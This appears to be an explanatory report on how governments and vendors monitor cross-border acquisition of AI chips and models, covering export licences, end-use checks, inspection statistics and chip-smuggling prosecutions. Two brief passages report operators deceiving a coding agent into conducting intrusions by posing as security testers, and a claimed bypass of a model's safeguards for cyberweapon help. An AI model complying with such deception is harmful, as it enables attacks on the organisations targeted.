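# Monitoring who acquires advanced AI across borders, and what they use it for

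## What it means to acquire an AI system, and what a monitor needs to know

Monitoring the spread of advanced AI means finding out which countries and organisations obtain it, in what form, and what they use it for. Government export licensing agencies, intelligence services, companies that sell chips and models, and outside researchers all do this work. Their methods come from older controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Much of the difficulty arises because those controls assume that an item moves from one country to another, which often does not happen when someone acquires AI.

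Suppose a Shanghai logistics company rents 500 AI chips in a Malaysian data centre and uses them to run a model that a French company built. The data centre's owner has the chips, but while the Shanghai company pays the rent, it can do the same calculations as a firm that bought 500. It also has a copy of the French model, which it needs in order to run the model on rented machines and keeps when the lease ends. No chip has passed through Chinese customs. The chips were probably designed by an American firm and made in a Taiwanese factory, which gives two more governments a stake in who has acquired what. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with commentary, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for the advanced processors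 inside them.

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, supplies Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

### The vocabulary

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor for the calculations that train and run AI models. Many AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for computer graphics. An organisation's computing power is how much calculation it can do, which depends on how many chips it owns or rents and how fast they are.

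A model is a program that turns inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that make up the trained model, and whoever has them can run it. Training means using chips to adjust those numbers repeatedly against a very large body of data. Running the model, or inference, means using the finished weights to produce answers. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, and that a single cluster of only a few chips can then run it. An analyst can therefore learn something from a chip count about who can train a leading model, but very little about who can use one. By Barnett's figures, the 500 chips in Malaysia are far too few to train a leading model but plenty to run one.

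Models reach users in two main forms, open-weight and hosted. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines open-weight models as those whose developers provide the complete weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into units the model can process), a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. In practice, a model counts as open-weight if anyone may download its weights. A hosted model stays on its owner's or a cloud provider's servers, and people use it through an account.

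Export control laws require anyone sending certain items abroad to first get government permission, usually a licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. Its regulations define an item as a commodity, software or technology, so they cover more than hardware. The end use is the purpose the item serves. The end user is the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" it, which excludes freight agents and other intermediaries. Diversion is the movement of an item to an unauthorized place, user or use.

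That definition assumes that the end user both receives and uses the goods, but renting splits those roles between the Malaysian data centre, which receives the chips, and the Shanghai company, which uses them. Older practice does not help much. The Wassenaar Arrangement (2018), a group of states that coordinate their export controls, has a list of assurances for exporters to collect from buyers, which treats a firm that resells goods on the local market as the end user. If that convention were extended to firms that resell computing power, the paperwork would identify the reseller but not the customer the monitor wants to find. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is a recent US attempt to close part of this gap by requiring overseas data centres to look into who owns their customers.

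### Seven routes and the traces they leave

Buying chips leaves more records than other ways of acquiring AI. The maker has an order, the distributor an invoice, the carrier a waybill and customs a declaration. Where the law requires a licence, the export agency also has an application. The supply chain is also narrow enough for officials to monitor near its source, which is partly why Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. They add that such centres may be hard to detect and that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. However, Barnett points out that smuggled chips may lack the formal records on which financial and supply-chain tracing depends.

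When a customer rents chips, which export lawyers call remote access, one private company, the cloud provider, holds the record. The provider knows whose account it billed, for how many chips and for how long, but customs officers see none of this. If a reseller bought the capacity wholesale, the provider may know only the reseller, not the reseller's customers.

Downloading an open-weight model leaves, at most, an entry in the host website's log with a time, a network address and perhaps a user name. Anyone with a copy can pass it on without leaving a record. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that developers cannot recall such a model after release and that people can use it outside monitored environments.

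A user who opens an account with an AI company keeps only the model's answers. The company typically has the sign-up details, the payment record and, for as long as it retains them, the requests themselves, so this route produces the best evidence about use. Its evidence about identity can be poor. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals inside the US. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that the company disabled the models for everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign from domestic users. An email address and a bank card do not establish whether a user is "foreign" under US export rules, which count a natural person as foreign unless he or she is a US citizen, a lawful permanent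 resident or a member of certain protected groups.

Distillation lets an acquirer with an account on a hosted model build a model of its own. The acquirer sends the hosted model a large number of questions and trains a second model to imitate the answers, which transfers part of the first model's ability. The main sign visible to others is an unusual volume of methodical requests in the developer's logs, possibly spread over many accounts.

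Someone who steals a model's weights takes a copy, so the owner still has them after the theft. Any evidence is in the owner's own network logs, such as an unauthorized login or a very large outbound transfer, and the owner has to look for it.

The remaining way to acquire AI is to buy it inside a finished product, such as a camera that recognises faces or a targeting system. A customs entry may describe the camera but omit the software. Tenders, contracts and sales literature are more likely to mention the AI, but they may not identify the model or the chip, and the buyer may not know which ones the product uses.

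### The information a monitor needs

Export officials already have a template in the Wassenaar Arrangement's list. Its essential entries are the identity of the exporter and end user, a description of the goods, their quantity or value, and an indication of their intended use. The place of installation, a promise not to re-export and proof of delivery are optional. For AI chips, which are small, valuable and easy to resell, the optional entries matter at least as much as the essential ones. A monitor of AI needs to know seven things, and the case of the Shanghai company gives an idea of how hard each is to find out.

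- The user and its ultimate owner. The tenant on the lease may be a Singapore subsidiary under another name. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advises sellers to investigate a customer's corporate structure, because the US licence duty for advanced chips follows the headquarters of the end user's ultimate parent as well as its own. Ownership does not yet count everywhere in US law: under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a rule that would carry restrictions on listed companies over to their affiliates stays on hold until 10 January 2027.
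- The item, meaning which chip and which model, down to the version. The company may have altered the French model by further training, in which case its maker's description no longer quite fits.
- The quantity. For rented chips this is a number of chips multiplied by time. Five hundred chips running for a year come to 4.38 million chip-hours, as much calculation as 10,000 of the same chips do in about 18 days. Chips also differ in speed, which US export rules measure by total processing performance (TPP): trillions of operations per second times the bit length of each operation.
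- The place. The chips are in Malaysia, the people who use them are in China, and a monitor who records only one of the two will misread the case.
- The purpose. The company says that it plans lorry routes.
- The intermediaries. A distributor sold the chips, the data centre installed them and a broker may have resold the capacity. US licence applicants must disclose all parties to a transaction, and the Bureau of Industry and Security distinguishes the purchaser, the intermediate consignee (who takes possession only to deliver the goods), the ultimate consignee and the end user.
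- Changes after delivery. The tenant may sublet, a new owner may buy the company, or the chips may move. An applicant for a US licence must promptly report any material change in the facts, which presumes that somebody tells the applicant.

No single party in the example could fill in this list. The chip maker knows the item, the number and the first buyer. The data centre operator knows the tenant, the hours and the place. The French developer may know that somebody downloaded its model. Only the Shanghai company knows for certain what the 500 chips are doing, and it has the strongest reason to give an answer that suits it.

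### Why purpose is harder to establish than possession

An inspector can in principle verify possession by locating and counting what someone holds, but purpose depends on how people use it afterwards. AI chips and models have an unusually wide range of uses, so examining them reveals little about their purpose. The same chip can plan lorry routes, help train a language model or process drone footage. A model that finds software flaws for people who want to repair them can find the same flaws for people who want to break in.

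In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent against roughly thirty organisations, and attributed the group with high confidence to the Chinese state. The operators had deceived the model into treating the work as defensive security testing, and according to Woodward and Rogoyski they delegated an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work to it. Anthropic was far better placed than any customs officer, because it hosted the model and could investigate the activity directly, but the operators still achieved some successful intrusions by lying about their purpose.

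Uses also change without a new purchase. A company that bought chips for weather forecasting in March can put them to military work in April, and no invoice, licence application or customs entry will record the change. The Wassenaar Arrangement's guidance states that even regular on-site controls cannot guarantee permanent compliance with the declared end use, and that they are useful only as information for future licensing decisions. An official who finds all 500 chips in the right racks has confirmed their location and number on that day, but not what they are used for.

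Scher and Thiergart judge that outsiders would probably struggle to classify the work chips are doing from measurements such as power consumption if a well-resourced state were trying to hide something. A verifier could instead re-run a sample of the declared work and compare the results, but would need a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets.

Lawmakers still write purpose into the rules. The November 2026 US rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to display. Someone must then distinguish a cluster that runs a recommender system from one that trains a language model, though both may contain the same chips. In practice, monitors infer purpose from signs that an order does not fit the customer. The Wassenaar Arrangement lists several, including when a customer orders far more than it plausibly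 needs, lacks the technical knowledge to use the goods, or turns down routine installation and maintenance. Under the US Bureau of Industry and Security's definition, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials may infer it from a seller's wilful avoidance of the facts, such as taking care not to ask what the chips are for.

The imbalance between the two kinds of evidence runs through all seven routes.

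| Route | Evidence of possession or access | Evidence of purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | Licences, customs records, inspections, court cases, estimates of national stocks, location tests | End-use declarations, signs that an order does not fit the buyer |
| Renting chips | Cloud providers' customer and billing records | Customers' declarations, patterns of chip use |
| Downloading weights | Download logs, later models built on the original | Publications or contracts that name the model |
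| Opening an account | Sign-up, payment and network records | Logs of requests and answers |
| Distilling a model | Bulk requests in the first developer's logs, likeness between two models' answers | Little, once the second model is running elsewhere |
| Stealing weights | Traces of the intrusion, court cases | Little, unless the thief uses the model openly |
| Buying a finished product | Public procurement records, contracts | Tender specifications, statements by police or armed forces |

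### Who monitors, and for which decisions

How much of this evidence a monitor needs depends on what it has to decide. Export agencies, which grant licences and punish violations, need facts about a named party and a particular shipment, and in a prosecution those facts have to stand up in court. Intelligence services work to give warning, and an intercepted message or an unexplained payment may be enough for that, but they often cannot publish what they know. The Wassenaar Arrangement lists liaison with intelligence services among the extra steps licensing authorities can take, which is one way secret information can affect a licence without appearing in it.

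Vendors decide whether to serve a customer and when to cut one off, and governments increasingly make them responsible for checking customers as well. In a know-your-customer check, a seller tries to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the product for. A January 2026 US rule on chip licences for China, published in the Federal Register, requires the company that receives the chips to run rigorous checks of this kind to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. That company holds the customer records needed for the checks, but it also earns money from the customers it screens.

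Researchers mostly inform trade policy, for which a national total can be more useful than the name of an individual acquirer. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Country Activity Tracker*, a public dashboard, compares countries by their AI research, patents and private investment. According to its documentation, the publication data come mainly from English-language sources and miss many Chinese papers, patent counts lag, and the investment figures exclude publicly traded companies. A trade official could use the tracker to see whether a country's AI research is growing, but it wasn't designed to show what AI a particular logistics company runs in Malaysia.

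Checking compliance with an international agreement is the most demanding purpose of monitoring. A prosecutor needs to prove only one violation, but a government that has accepted limits on its own AI needs confidence that its rival has no large hidden stock of chips and no forbidden model. Even an honest rival must be able to demonstrate this. Barnett sees military sites as a particular obstacle, because states may refuse to open them whether or not they contain AI chips. The problem may have no solution for model weights, since a state could delete every copy of a dangerous model and still be unable to prove it.

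## Licences, customs records and inspections

Governments learn about most legal chip sales from forms that exporters fill in before the goods leave, and from a small number of inspections afterwards. The 500 chips in the Malaysian data centre are a useful example, partly because exporters may never fill in several of these forms for them.

### One shipment on paper

The exporter first classifies the chips by matching them to an entry on the US control list. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. The entries are based on technical measures such as total processing performance (TPP), so an exporter can usually classify a chip from its data sheet. Whether the sale then needs a licence depends on the destination, the buyer and the buyer's ultimate parent. A sale to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia needs one, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed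 China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), but a sale to a Malaysian-owned data centre may not, even if the data centre's tenant is from Shanghai. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access is partly a response to that problem.

Where the rules require a licence, the exporter tells the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) who will take delivery, who will use the item and for what. Officials from the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments read the application, then approve it, refuse it or send it back for more information. If they have doubts about the buyer, they can first ask for a visit to the buyer, or they can attach conditions to the licence, such as a ban on connecting a computer to a wide-area network. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, found in *Export Controls* (2004) that 99 per cent of the licences for "countries of concern"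 from 2000 to 2002 had conditions. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

The buyer signs an end-user statement, which identifies the buyer and describes what it wants the goods for. For some sales to China, the Chinese government issues a certificate for this purpose. Exporters can check these statements to a limited extent. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) suggests comparing the declared use with corporate records to see whether it fits the customer's business, and adds that cloud providers could do the same if export rules came to cover them. A logistics company that says it will use the chips to plan lorry routes would easily pass this check.

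When goods leave a US port, the exporter files an electronic declaration and the carrier issues a waybill. These documents, together with the purchase order and invoice, show the shipment's contents, origin and destination. BIS specialists search millions of such records each year, mostly by hand. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes new specialists who lacked the clearance to query some export systems and worked from spreadsheets that colleagues had pulled for them. Outside researchers can read much less, because US law treats licence applications and export declarations as confidential, with narrow exceptions. If the 500 chips flew straight from a Taiwanese factory to Malaysia, there is no US export declaration, because they never passed through a US port.

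Transit countries can fill some of that gap. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit for the export, transhipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin. This gives a second government a record of the chips if someone declares them when they leave Malaysia. The permit requirement does not cover chips that stay in Malaysia while a customer in Shanghai uses them remotely. Other transit points have relied more on admitting US inspectors. In 2003, Hong Kong officials told GAO that US personnel could check any items they wanted without giving notice.

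Chips are hardest to trace when they are resold. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, according to a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). The buyer and seller keep the invoice for each sale, and officials usually see it only if they ask. Licence conditions get lost in the same way. When GAO staff visited 25 companies in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia, only five had a copy of the conditions they were supposed to follow. One Indian firm, when asked for its copy, produced the sales contract instead.

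These records are decent evidence of what the parties declared on the day of the sale. Even false records have some value, because prosecutors can charge people for submitting them. In October 2024, for example, a US court sentenced a man to home confinement and a fine for submitting false export documents for a stolen-vehicle smuggling operation, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's annual report. But the records change only when somebody reports a change, and the exporter may not know that the data centre has a new tenant.

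### End-use checks

Finding out what happened to goods after delivery requires an inspection. A BIS specialist uses shipping records, licences and intelligence reports to identify risky shipments, then notifies the foreign government or the company of the visit. An officer goes to the site, looks for the goods, collects evidence and recommends a rating. The rating is "favourable" if the end user is complying with the licence and the regulations, "unfavourable" if the officer saw signs of misuse or diversion, and "unverified" if the officer could not complete the check, for instance because the company refused access or had no office at its address.

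In fiscal year 2025, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, 54 before a licence decision and 1,786 after shipment. Officers stationed at embassies and consulates did about 88 per cent of them. There were only 11 such officers in 2025, according to a bill summary on Congress.wiki (2025), so each did nearly 150 checks on average. The bill would post at least 20. BIS's total covers every kind of controlled good, from firearms to machine tools, so the number of checks on AI chips must be smaller, perhaps much smaller. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, under 1 per cent of exported items are checked each year.

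The Bureau of Industry and Security planned to spend $239 million on defence-related work in 2026, about double the 2024 figure, according to its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). The administration has requested $450 million for the whole agency in 2027, which Avellar thinks would still be too little.

The auditors complained about method as much as money. For checks aimed at Russia and Belarus in 2022 and 2023, one specialist searched shipments up to 12 months old while another went back five years. Most of the specialists they interviewed did not know about or use the agency's targeting guide. Of 157 checks the auditors reviewed, 111 had no shipping records or site evidence in the central system. For seven, the specialists could find no supporting documents, including the officer's trip report. BIS was also slow to act on its officers' findings. It took up to 706 days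 to put an unverified company on its internal watch list, and it never added 15 others.

### The supercomputer precedent

In the late 1990s, Congress ordered officials to visit every exported high-performance computer, which is roughly what strict monitoring of AI chips would involve today. Regulators measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a forerunner of TPP. From 1996, the US sorted countries into four tiers. In the third, which included China, Russia, India and Israel, sales to military buyers needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS and sales to civilian buyers above 7,000. Between those thresholds, the exporter decided for itself whether the customer was civilian.

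Within a year, several machines had reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China without licences. Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998 by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a mid-range machine to a civilian buyer in a third-tier country. Other agencies had ten days to object. The department also had to carry out a post-shipment check on every machine above 2,000 MTOPS that went to those countries, whether or not it was licensed.

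GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reviews the first results of the advance notice. Agencies objected to 101 of 938 proposed sales. Of the resulting licence applications, the department approved 16, refused 6 and returned 79 without a decision, which in practice blocked those sales. Some exporters then shipped machines just slow enough not to need a licence.

Officials completed checks on only 104 of the 390 covered machines that companies exported in the first year. China received 191 of the machines, and officials checked one of them. They could not check 105 because the Chinese government had refused all visits before a June 1998 arrangement. Another 82 arrived later, but officials could not check them because the sales lacked the Chinese end-user certificate that the arrangement required.

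Officials rated all 104 completed checks favourable. That total excluded a check still under way, which had found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers on to a military user.

The inspectors' instructions were good, and parts of them would suit an AI data centre. Inspectors were to record the serial number, ask whether anyone had upgraded the machine, judge whether security looked too strict for a commercial site, and find out who had remote access and why. But a serial number is much easier to verify than an answer about remote users. GAO testified to the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee in May 2000 that the visits helped to detect and deter physical diversion but, as officials traditionally conducted them, did not verify how anyone used the computers.

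Faster hardware also led the government to raise its thresholds. In July 1999, it raised the civilian licensing level to 12,300 MTOPS. Later guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, archived in 2004, required post-shipment reports only above 190,000 MTOPS. The Commerce Department had warned that rising computing power and falling prices would soon make it impossible to visit every machine. GAO replied that the department had no analysis showing when this would happen. That was a fair criticism, but there was little doubt about the trend. A fixed TPP threshold has the same problem, since more chips will exceed it as hardware improves.

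GAO's 2004 review covered goods of all kinds with both civilian and military uses. Officials had checked 428 of the 7,680 licences for countries of concern, about 6 per cent, and rated 82 per cent of those checks favourable. In 62 favourable cases, agents had not seen the item. Often they had visited the importer and taken its word about the user. About three-quarters of the agents who answered GAO's survey had no training in electronics or several other technologies involved in most of the checks. The Commerce Department objected that GAO expected too much of the visits, which were one source among several. Its officials also said that no closed enforcement case had started from a visit. GAO acknowledged that the visits might deter some people, but these figures don't measure that effect.

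### What a sample of inspections can show

Low coverage is not fatal in itself. Suppose that smugglers have diverted a share f of all exported chips, and an inspector picks chips at random from the full list. Each pick has a probability of 1 − f of being where it should be. If the inspector checks n chips, the chance that all of them are in place is (1 − f)^n, so the chance of finding at least one diverted chip is:

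1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 per cent of the chips on a list have been diverted, an inspector who checks 300 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one (0.99^300 is about 0.05). That chance is almost the same whether the list has 50,000 chips or five million. If only 0.1 per cent have been diverted, the inspector needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance. Both sample sizes are feasible, since an inspector can read hundreds of serial numbers in one data centre.

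The calculation fails when an inspector checks many chips at only a few sites, because the formula treats each check as independent and chips don't go missing one at a time. If 100,000 chips are spread evenly over 100 data centres and a smuggler empties one of them, the share diverted is still 1 per cent. But an inspector who visits three sites and reads 100 serial numbers at each has only a 3 in 100 chance of having picked the empty site. Drawing the 300 serial numbers at random from the whole list would restore the 95 per cent chance of detection, but only because the inspector would have to visit about 95 of the 100 sites. When diversion is concentrated, the chance of detecting it depends on the number of sites visited, and each site requires a separate trip.

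Real checks also differ from the formula because BIS targets suspicious shipments rather than choosing at random. Of the 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus, 38 were unfavourable and 94 unverified, but these figures can't be used to estimate what share of all exports is diverted. Targeting could make each visit more productive than a random one if the specialists are good at it, but this is hard to tell because each specialist uses a different method.

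The machines that inspectors can visit are not a random sample either. Checks on 104 supercomputers found no diversion, which in a random sample would have ruled out a diversion rate above about 2.8 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But the sample included almost no machines from China, where nearly half of all the machines were. Advance notice also weakens inspections, because a holder who knows the date of a visit may be able to bring chips back for it.

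Avellar would keep physical inspections for high-risk exports and use cheaper electronic location tests to decide where to send people, which seems the sensible use of 11 officers.

### Licensing more than chips

While BIS struggled to track chips, the US government tried to extend licensing beyond them. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip licensing to most of the world. The rule also created a control-list entry for the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published them. A company sending such weights to a foreign data centre could have needed a licence, and its application would have shown monitors who the recipient was.

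The entry for weights produced no such records. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, Export Compliance Daily reported. BIS's 2026 regulatory plan still scheduled the formal rescission for the end of that fiscal year, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier.

The partly suspended rule also caused confusion about chip controls. It had moved some older licence requirements to a different part of the regulations, and Tech Times reports that exporters began to ask whether BIS had suspended those too. In May 2026, an anonymous memo circulated in Washington claiming that Chinese firms' subsidiaries could now buy advanced chips freely. BIS issued guidance confirming the rule about ultimate parents, and insisted that the requirement had applied continuously since November 2023. Some officials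 reportedly disagreed in private. Any exporter who thought the requirement was suspended would not have applied for a licence, so the licence records for that period may be missing the sales that matter most to a monitor.

By then, the government had also reopened direct sales to China of the H200, an Nvidia chip one generation behind the company's best. On 13 January 2026, BIS moved from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review, subject to conditions described in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026). The exporter must certify that the sale will not materially delay US orders or divert factory capacity from US customers, and that total shipments to China will not exceed half of equivalent shipments to US users. The chips must pass through a US testing laboratory on the way, which lets the government collect a 25 per cent tariff. Besides the customer checks against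 unauthorised remote use, licensees must identify downstream users and restrict resale.

Officials have a fair chance of checking the first group of conditions. They can use Nvidia's order book and shipping records to check the volume cap, and the detour through a US laboratory brings chips made in Taiwan through American customs, which they would normally bypass. The conditions on use are harder to check. Tang and Tran point out that chips can move after import, that shell companies can hide who benefits, and that Chinese policy deliberately mixes civilian and military work. They cite an estimate that the policy could allow just under a million H200s. The disclosure of prospective remote users improves on the old end-user statement because it covers the people who will run the machines, but it is still only a declaration made before the chips arrive.

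The Commerce Department went further on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The government did not publish the order, but he thinks it was probably an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company without the usual public consultation.

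The legal argument depended on what Anthropic would be exporting. A control on weights fits the law best, but a hosted model's weights stay on the servers, so such a control would mainly have affected Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government could also treat dangerous answers, such as instructions that help someone carry out a cyberattack, as controlled technology. To cover every foreign user, it had to treat merely using the model as an export. Rozenshtein doubts that the law extends that far. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to cover remote access because officials had not traditionally applied export controls to online software. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that export controls normally aim at a defined end use, such as developing a weapon, and this order had none.

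The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards and could get help with a working cyberweapon. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor flaws, which other public models could find too.

About two weeks after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, Tech Policy Press reported. A monitor could use such a list, because the developer would know which customers to admit and the government would know which to ask about. But only Anthropic's logs could show what those customers did with their access. The government then relaxed the controls more broadly, and Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide by 1 July, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government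 standoff* (Bove, 2026).

The episode left something close to a licensing system for models. A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework for the most capable ones, but the Center for American Progress argues that after the Anthropic order the framework was voluntary in name only. When Conner (2026) reviewed the framework in October in *The Many Open Questions*, the administration had still not released its text, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it allowed developers to share them with other governments.

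## Smuggling cases and what they reveal

Licensing officials mostly read what exporters choose to declare. Criminal investigators can also demand invoices, bank records and messages, so court cases contain some of the most detailed public evidence of how AI chips are diverted from their declared destinations. Most of it is allegations not yet tested in court. In the Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026), US officials counted 17 people charged in six investigations under the Trump administration, over alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars, but gave no number of convictions.

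### Megaspeed

Authorities in the US, Singapore and Malaysia are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese firms. They mainly want to know whether its chips stayed in data centres in Southeast Asia or went on to China.

The US Commerce Department opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, after its own monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity. In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs began a separate investigation of several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations in the purchase of servers. Singapore did not learn of the US interest in Megaspeed until 24 June 2025, about four months into its own investigation, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

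In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. On 24 June, BIS agents carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Singapore police interviewed her the same day and impounded her passport. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side of the US inquiry.

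By then Megaspeed had probably bought many chips. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) cites earlier reporting that the company bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, and says US officials have not disclosed how much of this came before Nvidia's stop. The figure covers purchases, and no authority has published an estimate of how many of the chips left the data centres.

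Singapore's police had trouble getting records from abroad. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the local market, so the police needed to compare the companies' declarations with records from the countries the servers came from and went to. They sought information about Supermicro, an American server maker, which gave them limited cooperation. They have also asked the US Justice Department and the FBI for help several times since September 2025, and Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs describes the response as limited too. This may have been because US prosecutors were building a case against people at Supermicro, though neither government has said so.

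In February 2026, the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed any offence connected with the declarations, but judged that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to downplay her role in Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

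The case became widely known in November 2026. On 13 November, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether Megaspeed's local unit, SpeedMatrix, had re-exported any chips. It added that it had never cleared either company, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Four days later, the US departments confirmed their criminal investigation. Megaspeed says that it treats export controls "extremely seriously" and has been cooperating with the US investigation. It has also engaged an American law firm to count all its chips. A full count could answer many of the open questions, provided that someone other than Megaspeed can check it.

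Charges linked to Megaspeed followed on 8 December. In the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), prosecutors accuse Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen, of using his own companies as a front for server orders he placed for Megaspeed and for customers in China. They say some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military. Scribner (2026) reports in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* that Shao allegedly financed purchases and helped coordinate shipments, and that he faces up to 30 years in prison. He is a fugitive. Neither Megaspeed nor Alice Huang is a defendant, and no court has found that Megaspeed's chips went to China.

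### The Supermicro case

Prosecutors added Shao to a case opened in March 2026 against three people associated with Supermicro. *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) identifies two of them as Yih-Shyan Liaw, a senior vice president and board member, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan. Liaw also co-founded the company, and Gerut (2026) notes that it had broken export-control rules before. Supermicro is not a defendant, and it told Singh, Freifeld and Nellis of Reuters that it had cooperated with investigators, presumably the American ones.

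Converge Digest's breakdown of the indictment lists about $2.5 billion in server purchases during 2024 and 2025. That total includes about $510 million of American-assembled systems that prosecutors say went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, the last weeks before companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule. The timing may or may not be a coincidence. News reports commonly describe this as a $2.5 billion smuggling case, but the $510 million figure is the better one to quote for diversion because prosecutors have tied it to particular weeks.

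If the allegations are true, some of the people selling the servers knew where the servers were going. A photograph in the indictment shows Shao and Liaw visiting a US manufacturer's office in California in early January 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Prosecutors say the defendants used false records, staged inspections and thousands of dummy servers to deceive the company's compliance staff and US authorities. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) describes the dummies as replicas of servers that had already left for China.

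Replicas change the arithmetic of inspections. The formula for random checks, 1 − (1 − f)^n, assumes that the inspector always notices a missing chip. Suppose instead that a replica stands in for every missing chip and the inspector recognises a replica with probability p. The chance of catching anything is then:

1 − (1 − pf)^n

If 1 per cent of chips have been diverted and replaced with replicas (f = 0.01), an inspector who checks 300 chips (n = 300) and recognises every replica has a 95 per cent chance of detecting at least one. That chance falls to 26 per cent if the inspector recognises only one replica in ten.

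Liaw is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive like Shao.

### The 917 servers

Singapore's main prosecution started with an anonymous tip-off. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that no foreign government had prompted it and that the United States had made no request. The Star's *Servers likely containing Nvidia chips exported to Malaysia may have been bound* (2025) reports that servers from Dell and Supermicro went from the US to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia, and that Shanmugam did not know whether they had stayed there.

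Most of the accused were officers of a group of companies called Aperia. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) alleges that between November 2023 and February 2025 they falsely told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Another defendant, Li Ming, allegedly told Supermicro that a company he controlled would keep its servers and lease them out. The police have also barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million, and say that about S$38 million of the money used to buy it came from crime.

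In November 2026, prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, who held senior posts at two companies. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that the companies allegedly bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, and that Shi faces one money-laundering charge for each transaction. If every server held eight AI chips, a common design, the total would be about 7,300 chips. Five people and six companies now face charges.

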